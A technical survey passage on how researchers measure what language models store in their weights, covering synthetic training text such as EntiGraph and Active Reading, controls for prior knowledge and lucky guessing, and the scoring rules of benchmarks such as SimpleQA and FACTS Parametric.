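Training on the EntiGraph text raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%, which is about 770 more right answers. Yang and colleagues also trained models on random samples of the text and found that each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. A curve based on their formula fits the results closely and levels off at about 64.5%, but it has seven adjustable constants, so that limit is a loose guess.

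Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such narrow text may have damaged the model's general command of English, or that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it. An open-book score would have helped distinguish these explanations, because damage to the model's English should lower that score too.

They also tried plain rephrasing and used three prompts to rewrite each article in language for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia, and in words that only a scholar would understand. Accuracy improved much more slowly than with EntiGraph, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens. The comparison covers less than a tenth of EntiGraph's range, but the gap was already clear.

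Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training text, Llama might have learned GPT-4's knowledge instead of the articles'. But the trained model beat GPT-4's own closed-book score of 51.30%, so it can't simply have absorbed what GPT-4 remembered. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), also reports a version in which the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the training text instead, producing 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4 Turbo's text but rose at the same rate, and it still ended above GPT-4's closed-book score.

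The thesis also checks whether the EntiGraph text is true. The researchers read 150 random sentences and judged 53% of them subjective. The articles supported 94% of the others, leaving about four unsupported sentences out of 70. The subjective sentences matter because many QuALITY questions ask for interpretation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote with the article in its context, so its text contains its own interpretation of the story, and the trained model may answer some questions by recalling that interpretation. This still counts as parametric knowledge, but some of that knowledge is about GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of the articles.

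EntiGraph also worked on a smaller, more technical corpus, though it helped less. Yang reports that training on text about 15 Coursera lecture transcripts raised accuracy on the matching exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%.

### Summaries from memory

A request for a summary gives the model almost nothing to work from, unlike a multiple-choice question. Yang and colleagues trained the EntiGraph model further on general conversations so that it would follow instructions. They then asked it for a short and a long summary of each article, giving only the title and author.

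GPT-4 scored the summaries by splitting each one into single claims and using the article to judge whether each claim was true. It then sorted the true claims into salient ones, which contribute to the article's main message, and cosmetic details. The team divided the numbers of false and salient claims by those for a human-written summary of the same article, then averaged the results. A model can't do well on both measures by padding its summaries with made-up claims, because these raise the false count.

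When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles made many more false claims but hardly any more salient ones. The EntiGraph model added salient claims with only a small rise in false ones, at a level similar to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of training text, its short summaries had about as many salient claims as the rephrasing model's and fewer false ones.

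In its summary of "Beach Scene", the model trained on the original articles described a painting of people enjoying a day at the beach. The EntiGraph model described Purnie, his power to stop time, his trip to the ocean and the explorers who try to capture him. But it called him "a young boy", though he is an animal. A multiple-choice test would probably have missed that mistake unless a question asked what Purnie was.

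### Four-fifths of the gain from retrieval

For the open-book test, Yang and colleagues built a retrieval system that split the articles into chunks and labelled each with its article's title, author and year. For every question, the system found the 128 closest chunks, and a second model picked the best few to put in the context. The top eight chunks included one from the right article for 99.63% of questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the entire article instead.

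| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Text in the open-book context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 39.49% | 60.35% | Retrieved chunks |
| Llama 3 8B, after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% | Retrieved chunks |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% | 72.60% | Whole article |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% | 86.09% | Whole article |

Retrieval raised the untrained model's accuracy by 20.86 points, and training raised it by 16.73 points without retrieval. The share of the retrieval gain that training recovered is

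$$\frac{56.22 - 39.49}{60.35 - 39.49} = \frac{16.73}{20.86} \approx 80\%.$$

This figure is useful for deciding whether to train a model on a set of documents or give it a search system. It doesn't mean that the model stored 80% of what the articles contain. With retrieval, the untrained model still got four in ten questions wrong, even though the system nearly always found the right article. Some of those errors may have come from chunks taken from the wrong part of the article, and others from a small model misreading them. If retrieval had lifted Llama to GPT-4's 86.09%, the same closed-book gain would have been only 36% of the retrieval gain. The usual correction for lucky guesses wouldn't change the ratio, because it multiplies both gains by the same factor.

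Yang and colleagues conclude that training and retrieval complement each other because the trained model with retrieval scored highest of the Llama versions. But it beat the untrained model with retrieval by only 2.25 points. With 4,609 questions, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points either way, so chance could account for some of that lead. If training and retrieval had helped with entirely different questions, their gains would have added up to a score of about 77%. The actual score was 62.60%, which suggests that they mostly helped with the same questions, or that many of the others were too hard for a model of this size in either condition.

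### What the questions measure

Besides guessing, a model can rule out implausible options, and seeing the correct option can help it recall the answer. Llama's score of 39.49% before training is therefore a poor estimate of how much it knew about the articles. The gain from training is more informative, but a model that has learned half of a plot could also get better at ruling out options.

Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. GPT-4 missed about 14% of the questions even when given the whole article. Asked what an author thinks, a model might remember every relevant passage and still draw the wrong conclusion. A test meant only to measure which facts the model had stored would use simpler questions.

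The model also reasoned before it answered. The prompt contained five solved examples, each with a line or two of reasoning. The team based the examples on famous books such as *Moby-Dick* and *1984* to avoid revealing anything about the QuALITY texts. Reasoning lets a model recall several facts and combine them, so the score includes answers it might not have produced immediately.

Models sometimes failed to give their answer in the required format, especially after training on the articles. The team therefore drew 64 responses to each question, discarded those without a readable answer and chose one of the rest at random. This keeps formatting failures from being mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Taking the most common answer instead could have raised the scores.

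The article's title makes the question clear, but it also helps the model remember the article. EntiGraph prompts the writing model to put the title in its section headings, and the test questions begin with the same title. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found in preliminary experiments that leaving labels such as titles and authors out of the training text lowered accuracy. The QuALITY score therefore measures what the model can recall when the question names the article. The model may recall less for a user who has forgotten the title.

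One of Yang and colleagues' examples suggests that the title isn't always necessary. They asked the model how dentistry in the United States had changed, without mentioning Plotz's article. Its answer mentioned cosmetic dentistry, virtual reality glasses and massage therapy, all of which also appeared in its summary of the article. To measure how much the title helps, an evaluator could write a second version of each question that identifies the article by its characters or events instead of its title, and compare the scores.

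### Active Reading

EntiGraph uses the same kind of request for every article. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead let the model choose how to study each document. The model first proposes strategies suited to the text, such as putting historical events on a timeline or linking a new fact to something familiar, then applies each one separately to write training text. In the task-specific version, the model is also told what sort of test to expect, and it generates likely questions before choosing its strategies.

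The main test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions that each had at least one Wikipedia page as a reference document. These questions have no answer options, so guessing helps much less than on QuALITY. The second test, FinanceBench, had 10,231 questions about company filings, and some of the questions required calculation or reasoning. Lin and colleagues generated about four billion words of training text for each method, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

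| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA subset | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.42% | 3.93% | 6.00% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 18.43% | 10.49% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 43.87% | 17.64% |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.87% | 44.23% | 17.16% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.25% | 61.49% | 25.16% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 66.18% | 26.83% |
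| No further training, right document in the context | 65.85% | 84.71% | 44.36% |

On the SimpleQA subset, the model trained with task-specific Active Reading did as well from memory as the untrained model did with the right document. The same calculation as for EntiGraph gives a share of 101%. But Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model, scored 90.55% with the documents, so the trained model still missed about a quarter of the questions that a good reader could answer from them.

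On FinanceBench, answering with the documents available kept a clear advantage. Lin and colleagues attribute the overall gap to questions that need reasoning, but their figures only partly support this. The general version of Active Reading recovered 77% of the open-book gain on finding information and 54% overall, which fits their explanation. However, it trailed the open-book score by slightly more on finding information (18.5 points) than overall (17.5 points).

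The SimpleQA result is also weaker evidence of learning new facts than the QuALITY result. Lin and colleagues point out that pretraining exposes every mainstream language model to Wikipedia several times. Despite its low starting score, Llama may have already stored some of these facts, and the extra training may have made them easier to recall.

Corpus size also matters. When Lin and colleagues added four and then sixteen times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They restored it with a much higher learning rate and a larger amount of ordinary pretraining text, keeping the number of training steps on the original material the same. A method that does well on a few hundred documents may need different settings for a large collection.

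### The same test in 2026

Two groups used the QuALITY test again in 2026. Tang and colleagues' SPA scored 57.03% with the same amount of training text as EntiGraph, too close to EntiGraph's 56.22% to rank one above the other. Han and colleagues reached 68.2% with up to 700 million tokens, or about 2.6 million per article.

Han and colleagues first tested the existing methods and found that all of them, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, levelled off below the score of the untrained model with retrieval. They then mixed equal amounts of Active Reading documents and question-answer pairs. The answers included short explanations because training on bare answers had worked badly. They also told the model writing the documents to focus on a particular question each time, which made the documents more varied.

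| Model | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |

Better training text accounts for only part of the 12-point lead over EntiGraph's original result. Han and colleagues started from a newer Llama model that could already follow instructions, and they used a different prompt and retrieval system. Even before training, their Llama scored five points higher with retrieval than the one in the 2024 study.

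Both trained models recovered more than 100% of the retrieval gain. A model can't learn more than all of the articles' content, so the ratio can't be the share of that content it has learned. A trained model can outperform retrieval because it was trained on the whole article, presented in many ways, while the retrieval system supplies only a few chunks that a small model has to interpret while answering.

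Practice at answering questions also raises the score. Han and colleagues trained a model on documents about the QuALITY articles together with question-answer pairs from LongHealth, an unrelated set of medical records. It scored higher than a model trained on the same amount of QuALITY text without the medical questions. Those questions contained nothing about the articles, so they must have helped the model use what it had learned from the documents. Question-answer pairs about the QuALITY articles themselves helped even more, presumably because they also supplied facts. An evaluator who wants to separate the two effects can train a control model only on questions about unrelated documents and see how far its score rises.

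## How are prior knowledge and guessing ruled out?

Suppose a model trains on an article about Franklin D. Roosevelt and then answers, closed-book, that he was born in January 1882. The date came from the weights, but the model may have learned it in pretraining, before it saw the article. On other questions, it might work out the answer from common knowledge or guess.

Prior knowledge alone can produce high scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models with every search tool switched off solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions in four web-search benchmarks, and 38.9% on average. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, so lucky guesses probably raised the scores a little.

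### The floor and the ceiling

A closed-book score can be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the model's score without the document, before it is trained on the document, and includes whatever the model already knew, could infer or happened to guess. The ceiling is the score of that same model with the document in its context. Dividing the gain from training by the difference between floor and ceiling gives the share of the gap that training closed. This calculation gave 80% for EntiGraph, with retrieval as the ceiling.

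A score of 56% after training would be impressive if the floor were 15% and the ceiling 60%. The same score would show almost no learning if the floor were 55%, and if the ceiling were 95%, the model would still be missing much of what it could learn from the document.

Cho, Jeon and Choo report both in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026). They trained a model that couldn't see a document to imitate a copy of itself that could. Their documents were 20 research papers from QASPER, a dataset of questions about language technology papers, and 20 biomedical articles from BioASQ. These datasets have only a few questions per document, so GPT-5.4 wrote about 100 more for each document. The prompt required every question to name a specific entity and to be answerable only from the article. A program then dropped questions whose answers didn't appear in the article or that largely repeated an already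 accepted one.

| Model and test | Floor | Best score after training | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | .148 | .558 | .764 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, QASPER | .157 | .442 | .701 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | .151 | .486 | .748 | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | .151 | .426 | .713 | 49% |

The QASPER score is F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the gold answer, so .148 doesn't mean that 14.8% of answers were right. On BioASQ, the model lists up to five answers and gets full credit if the right one comes first, half credit if it comes second, and so on.

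Cho and colleagues rightly take the large gap between floor and ceiling as evidence that the questions are answerable from the document and mostly inaccessible without it, but the gap doesn't show that the questions are self-contained. An ambiguous question produces the same gap, because the document resolves the ambiguity as well as supplying the answer. For example, the human-written QASPER question "how are rare words defined?" would have a very low floor and a high ceiling, but it would be useless for testing what a model knows from its weights. The generated questions avoid this problem because they have to name an entity, as in "what mechanism is introduced by Cui2016Attention?"

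An average can also hide questions that are easy to answer without the source document. One human-written BioASQ question asks what structure chromatin in the nucleus is packed into, and many biology students could answer "nucleosome" without the article. Sometimes the whole test has this problem. One model in Kou and colleagues' study scored 70.6% before any training on the documents.

Cho and colleagues also built a test on which an untrained model scores practically zero. The document has 64 lines, each pairing a key with a random code, and the model has to recall the code when given the key. Even in the easiest version, the untrained model typically gave the right code a probability of less than one in a billion, so a right answer after training can't come from prior knowledge or luck. But a list of random codes is very different from an article, whose facts are connected and make sense.

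### Invented events

Fiction can give the same control with more natural text. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events, each based on a year and some random words. They told it to avoid time travel and other staples of science fiction so that the text could pass for ordinary web pages. GPT-4o expanded each event into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all.

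GPT-4o next attempted every question in two trials. In the blind trial it saw only the question, and in the informed trial it also had the document. It could reply that it didn't know. Success in the blind trial suggests that a question is guessable, while failure in the informed trial suggests that the question is faulty or very hard.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded exact duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o got right blind, which left 3,036. They recorded the informed results but didn't use them to remove questions, so some faulty ones probably remain. They prompted for unambiguous questions, but the set still includes ambiguous ones, such as "What did the diary become a symbol of?" A blind trial can't catch this problem, because the answer to a question about an unidentified diary is very hard to guess.

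They then continued pretraining several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, leaving out the questions. To score the models, they gave each question four answer options. A small language model picked the wrong options from the answers to other questions, choosing ones with a similar grammatical form.

In the most informative experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents about two-thirds of the events and never saw the rest.

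| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.91% | 45.31% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events (1,052 questions) | 30.51% | 43.44% | 12.9 |

The model's gain on events it had never read about was half a point smaller than its gain on events it had read about, a difference well within sampling error. Without the held-out events, an evaluator could have attributed the whole 13-point gain to learned facts, even though the events were fictional and the untrained model's baseline score was known.

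Poor answer options explain part of this result. For "Who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon?", the options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". Only the first is a person, so the question can be answered without the document. "Western and Eastern" was an option for nearly a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Of the questions that the model got right only after training, it had previously chosen this option for 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about held-out events.

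Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly general patterns in the fictional text rather than individual facts. However, the probability of the gold answers improved more when the training documents covered every event than when they left out a third of them, which suggests that the models also learned some facts. The multiple-choice test may have been too crude to show this. The team also released new answer options written by GPT-5 mini, but the training results use the old ones.

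The experiments also give evidence about how to write training text. Models trained on the bare fact sheets improved least on the questions, even though these sheets state the facts most plainly, and models trained on documents in several styles improved more.

Held-out facts are an easy control to add to any study of knowledge injection. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) pairs 50 trained facts with 50 similar facts that the model never trains on. It also calculates the score a model would get by always giving the most common trained answer for each type of fact. A model that has learned only which answers are common should score no higher than this.

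### Should the facts be real?

*MixSD* (2026) argues for testing with invented facts, because tests built on real facts may include ambiguous entity names, outdated information and facts the model already saw in pretraining. In a fictional world, the evaluator knows exactly what is true and where the model could have read it.

But a model may not learn invented facts in the same way as real ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured the probability an untrained model gave to various named things being real. It averaged .946 for real things and .008 for invented ones. A model can therefore recognise many invented names as fictional before training starts. This is a good reason not to assume that results from fiction carry over to news or company records, though it doesn't establish that the model learns facts about invented things more slowly.

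Testing a training method on real facts may make it look better than it is, as may have happened with Active Reading on SimpleQA. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models acquired new facts slowly, and others suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to recall what it stored in pretraining.

Some evaluators use real facts that the model had no chance to learn. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tests. It dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints. It selects papers by date because telling models to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably. Using recent papers helps rule out memory, but a model could still infer a result that is predictable.

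*AutoDataBench* (2026) uses a much earlier cutoff. It takes Talkie, a model whose base version trained only on English text published before 1931, and tries to teach it 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. The training text might describe Franklin Roosevelt as governor of New York, for example, but not as president. This method tests real facts while controlling well for prior knowledge, though a model trained on old text may learn differently from a current one.

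Teaching a model something new is also different from changing what it already believes, and *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. Its BLANK benchmark has 776 texts from real wiki pages that either postdate the model's training or cover questions on which the model showed no prior knowledge. An invented fact about an unknown person is closer to this case. For COUNTER, the researchers had the model write a page about a subject, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro replace its facts with consistent alternatives. The 252 resulting documents contradict what the model believed, including its mistakes, as a false birth date for Roosevelt would. They also ask each simple question several times and count a failure if the old answer appears even once.

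### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test with $m$ options, a model that knows nothing will get about $1/m$ of the questions right by guessing at random. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m},$$

and solving for $k$ gives the standard correction:

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

Correcting for guessing among four options lowers Llama 3 8B's QuALITY score from 39.49% to about 19% before EntiGraph training, and from 56.22% to about 42% after it. The gain from training grows from 16.7 points to 22.3, because guessing had raised the score before training more than the score after it.

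The correction assumes that every wrong answer is a failed random guess, so that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. If the model can always rule out one of the four options, its guesses succeed a third of the time. Replacing $1/4$ with $1/3$ in the formula turns the same scores into 9% and 34%. An attractive wrong option lowers the success rate of guesses below $1/m$, which makes the correction too harsh.

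FictionalQA shows that the assumption can fail badly. On the held-out events, the formula credits Llama 3.1 8B with 7% of the facts before training and 25% after. The model was never trained on these events, so both figures should be close to zero. The corrected score is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much a model knows.

A test can apply the correction through its scoring rule. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about generated investigation files, gives one point for a right choice among six options, takes away a fifth of a point for a wrong one and gives zero for declining to answer. If a model answers everything, its average score is

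$$p - \frac{1-p}{m-1} = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m},$$

which is the same formula. The advantage is that a model with no idea can decline without losing anything.

RECON also removed guessable questions. Three models tried all 1,604 questions without the files, and RECON discarded the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly, leaving 1,414. The paper notes that these models' scores without the files are no longer a fair baseline, because at most one of the three answered each remaining question correctly.

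After an evaluator discards the questions a model guessed correctly, the model can still guess correctly on the rest. If it guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions, it will get about 250 right. If the evaluator discards those questions, shuffles the options and asks the other 750 again, the model will get about 188 of them right by chance. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the baseline score again on the final questions, using fresh attempts.

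### Repeated questions

A model can also get test questions right because it was trained on nearly the same ones. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets. For each question, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a repeat for 32.5% of test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Most repeats differed from the test question by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" appears in the training set as "who played pink in the movie the wall".

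The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items that each system answered correctly. The lookup system uses only the training questions and their answers. It finds the training question most similar to the test question and repeats that question's answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated questions | New question, answer seen in training | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
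| T5, 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup of the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, with retrieval | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

About 70% of T5's correct answers were to the one-third of test questions that repeated training questions. BART did no better overall than the lookup system, so its score of 26.5% is very weak evidence that it learned facts during pretraining.

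The drop from 77.2% to 9.4% probably overstates the effect of repetition. As Lewis and colleagues note, common answers such as countries and famous people are rarer among the questions with new answers, so those questions are likely to be harder anyway. T5 still answered 9.4% of them correctly, so it could produce some answers that weren't in its practice questions.

When a test question repeats a training question, the weights hold the answer, so it counts as parametric knowledge. The mistake is to credit it to the wrong source. This matters for knowledge injection, where many methods train on generated question-answer pairs. Cho and colleagues used 616 to 1,286 pairs per document, enough for some to resemble test questions by chance. Answering the test questions with a lookup system built on the training pairs would show how much of a score repetition could explain.

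### When "unanswerable" is the right answer

In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) asked four OLMo models questions from several reading tests without showing them the passages. The models got between 2.42% and 5.81% right on SQuAD 1.1 and between 52.07% and 56.48% on SQuAD 2.0. Since SQuAD 2.0 reuses questions from SQuAD 1.1, the models can't plausibly have known ten times as many of its answers.

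The likely explanation is the questions that SQuAD 2.0 added. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. These make up 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in the development set, and the correct response to them is to give no answer. A system that never answers would score 50.1% on the development set and 48.9% on the test set.

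Wu and colleagues told the models in their prompt to reply "unanswerable" if a question couldn't be answered. That is a sensible reply to a vague question with no passage, and it is the gold answer for half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0. But it is always wrong on SQuAD 1.1, so the scores of 2% to 6% may even be too low.

This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't report answerable and unanswerable questions separately. For it to account for the highest score, between 54% and 56% of the 4,281 development questions that Wu and colleagues used would have to be unanswerable. That is slightly more than in the full set but quite possible for a selection. The same invitation may explain why one model scored only 36.35% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would average 50%.

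SQuAD 2.0 calls a question "unanswerable" if the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, even when the answer is known. For example, one passage mentions *Y. pestis*, the plague bacterium, without naming its discoverer, so "Who discovered Y. pestis?" counts as unanswerable. A model gets credit for replying "unanswerable" but not for correctly naming Alexandre Yersin from memory.

Wu and colleagues ran the blind test to find questions whose answers the models already knew, and excluded them from their main experiment. If the explanation is right, the models had merely declined to answer many of the excluded SQuAD 2.0 questions. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem on QASPER by scoring only answerable questions. An evaluator who lets models decline can record those replies separately and not count them as knowledge.

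## How do general factual benchmarks test the weights?

General factual benchmarks contain questions about the world at large, whereas tests of knowledge injection are based on chosen documents. The answer to a general benchmark question may come from anything in the model's pretraining data.

A model can repeat its training data faithfully and still be wrong, as with the outdated answers in Zhang and Choi's study. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that, when asked after the Paris Games, still names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by asking only about facts that don't change.

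### One stable answer

SimpleQA is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and it also supplied the test questions for Active Reading. OpenAI had human trainers write the benchmark's 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. Trainers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask for the city or the company. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer had to stay the same over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Trainers couldn't just add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would make the questions contrived.

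A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team kept only questions on which the two agreed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were right, 13 were the third trainer's mistakes, and 28 were caused by faulty questions, which gives the benchmark an error rate of about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. Some ambiguous questions, of the kind AmbigQA's annotators found by searching, therefore remained despite the strict rules and two independent answers.

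The questions also had to be hard. While writing a question, a trainer saw answers to it from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that contradicts the gold answer is incorrect, even if it hedges. Any other response counts as not attempted, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context.

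If $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the model is right on $c/(c+i+n)$ of all questions and $c/(c+i)$ of those it attempts. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of these two shares:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

A wrong answer adds two to the denominator and a declined question adds one, so declining does half as much damage.

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. Its accuracy is 30% and its F-score is $60/160$, or 37.5%. If it had guessed on those 40 and got four right, its accuracy would be higher, at 34%, but its F-score would be lower, also at 34%. If it had got eight right, both would be 38%, higher than without guessing.

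Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and point out that a model should always guess when it is at least 50% sure, but the incentive to guess is stronger than that. If $c$ is the number of correct answers and $D$ is the denominator of the F-score, one more attempt with probability $p$ of being right changes the expected score from $2c/D$ to $(2c+2p)/(D+1)$. This is an improvement whenever $p > F/2$, so the threshold for guessing is lower for weaker models. A model with an F-score of 37.5% gains from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right.

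Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. Claude would have matched GPT-4o's score if it had answered the questions it declined and got about 27% of them right, so the scores don't establish which model had stored more of the facts in its weights.

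In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking models by accuracy rewards confident guesses and so encourages developers to build models that make things up. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. When the rules were stated, GPT-5 mini became the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy before came from caution.

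They also tried announcing a penalty of three or nine points for each error. All four of the leading models they tested scored below zero under both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. That is a useful finding about overconfidence, but to measure what is in the weights, an evaluator should announce no penalty and ask for a best guess.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed OpenAI's questions and kept fewer than a quarter of them. They found a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that happened to have learned a list of those dates could gain more than two points.

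| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meaning or wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct non-numerical answers with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
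| Remove numerical answers with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong gold answers. The largest cut after the first came from a decision to respect publishers' wishes about crawling. But 145 of the 1,218 questions that reached the check for conflicting sources failed it. This 12% failure rate is four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated.

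The grading changes matter as much as the deletions. OpenAI's grader required a number to match the gold answer to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues gave each number its own acceptable range, so 8,333 now counts as correct when the gold answer is 8,282 UN Volunteers. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points with the same questions and the same weights. Some of the ranges are generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and any answer within about 5% of 2.1 million gets credit.

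The grader was also told to ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the gold answer, and to mark a list of possible answers "not attempted" if the model never chooses one.

On the finished set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3%. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of all the questions correctly, but it attempted just over a third of them. It got 54.1% of its attempts right, close to Gemini's 55.9%.

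Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, describes a fix for this on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 it began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. It chose this wording after testing nine instructions and the bare question on twelve models. With the bare question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. It also reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score. This design is better for measuring parametric knowledge, because a declined question doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Some lucky guesses will count as correct, but probably few, since the questions aren't multiple choice.

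### What search adds

SimpleQA draws on a wide range of sources, and a model may not have been trained on some of them. For FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that gives the model only the question, Cheng and colleagues required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, which they assume all large models were trained on. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to mean that the fact was missing from the model's training data.

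The team started from questions that reflected the interests of many users and picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, gave each question a provisional answer, and the team kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, then answered without search, and the team discarded every question that any of them got right. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, and could correct them. This left 2,104 questions.

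Since these questions resemble search queries, some are less precise than the team's rules require. One is "cristian mijares record", which mentions neither boxing nor a date. Its answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws.

Half of the questions are public and half are private, so a developer can't train on the whole test, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on material from SimpleQA Verified. To limit this risk, Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation. That makes leaks much less useful, but two models may be tested on different questions.

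The table sets the FACTS Parametric scores of seven of the fifteen models in December 2025 beside their scores on the suite's search test.

| Model | FACTS Parametric, no search | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

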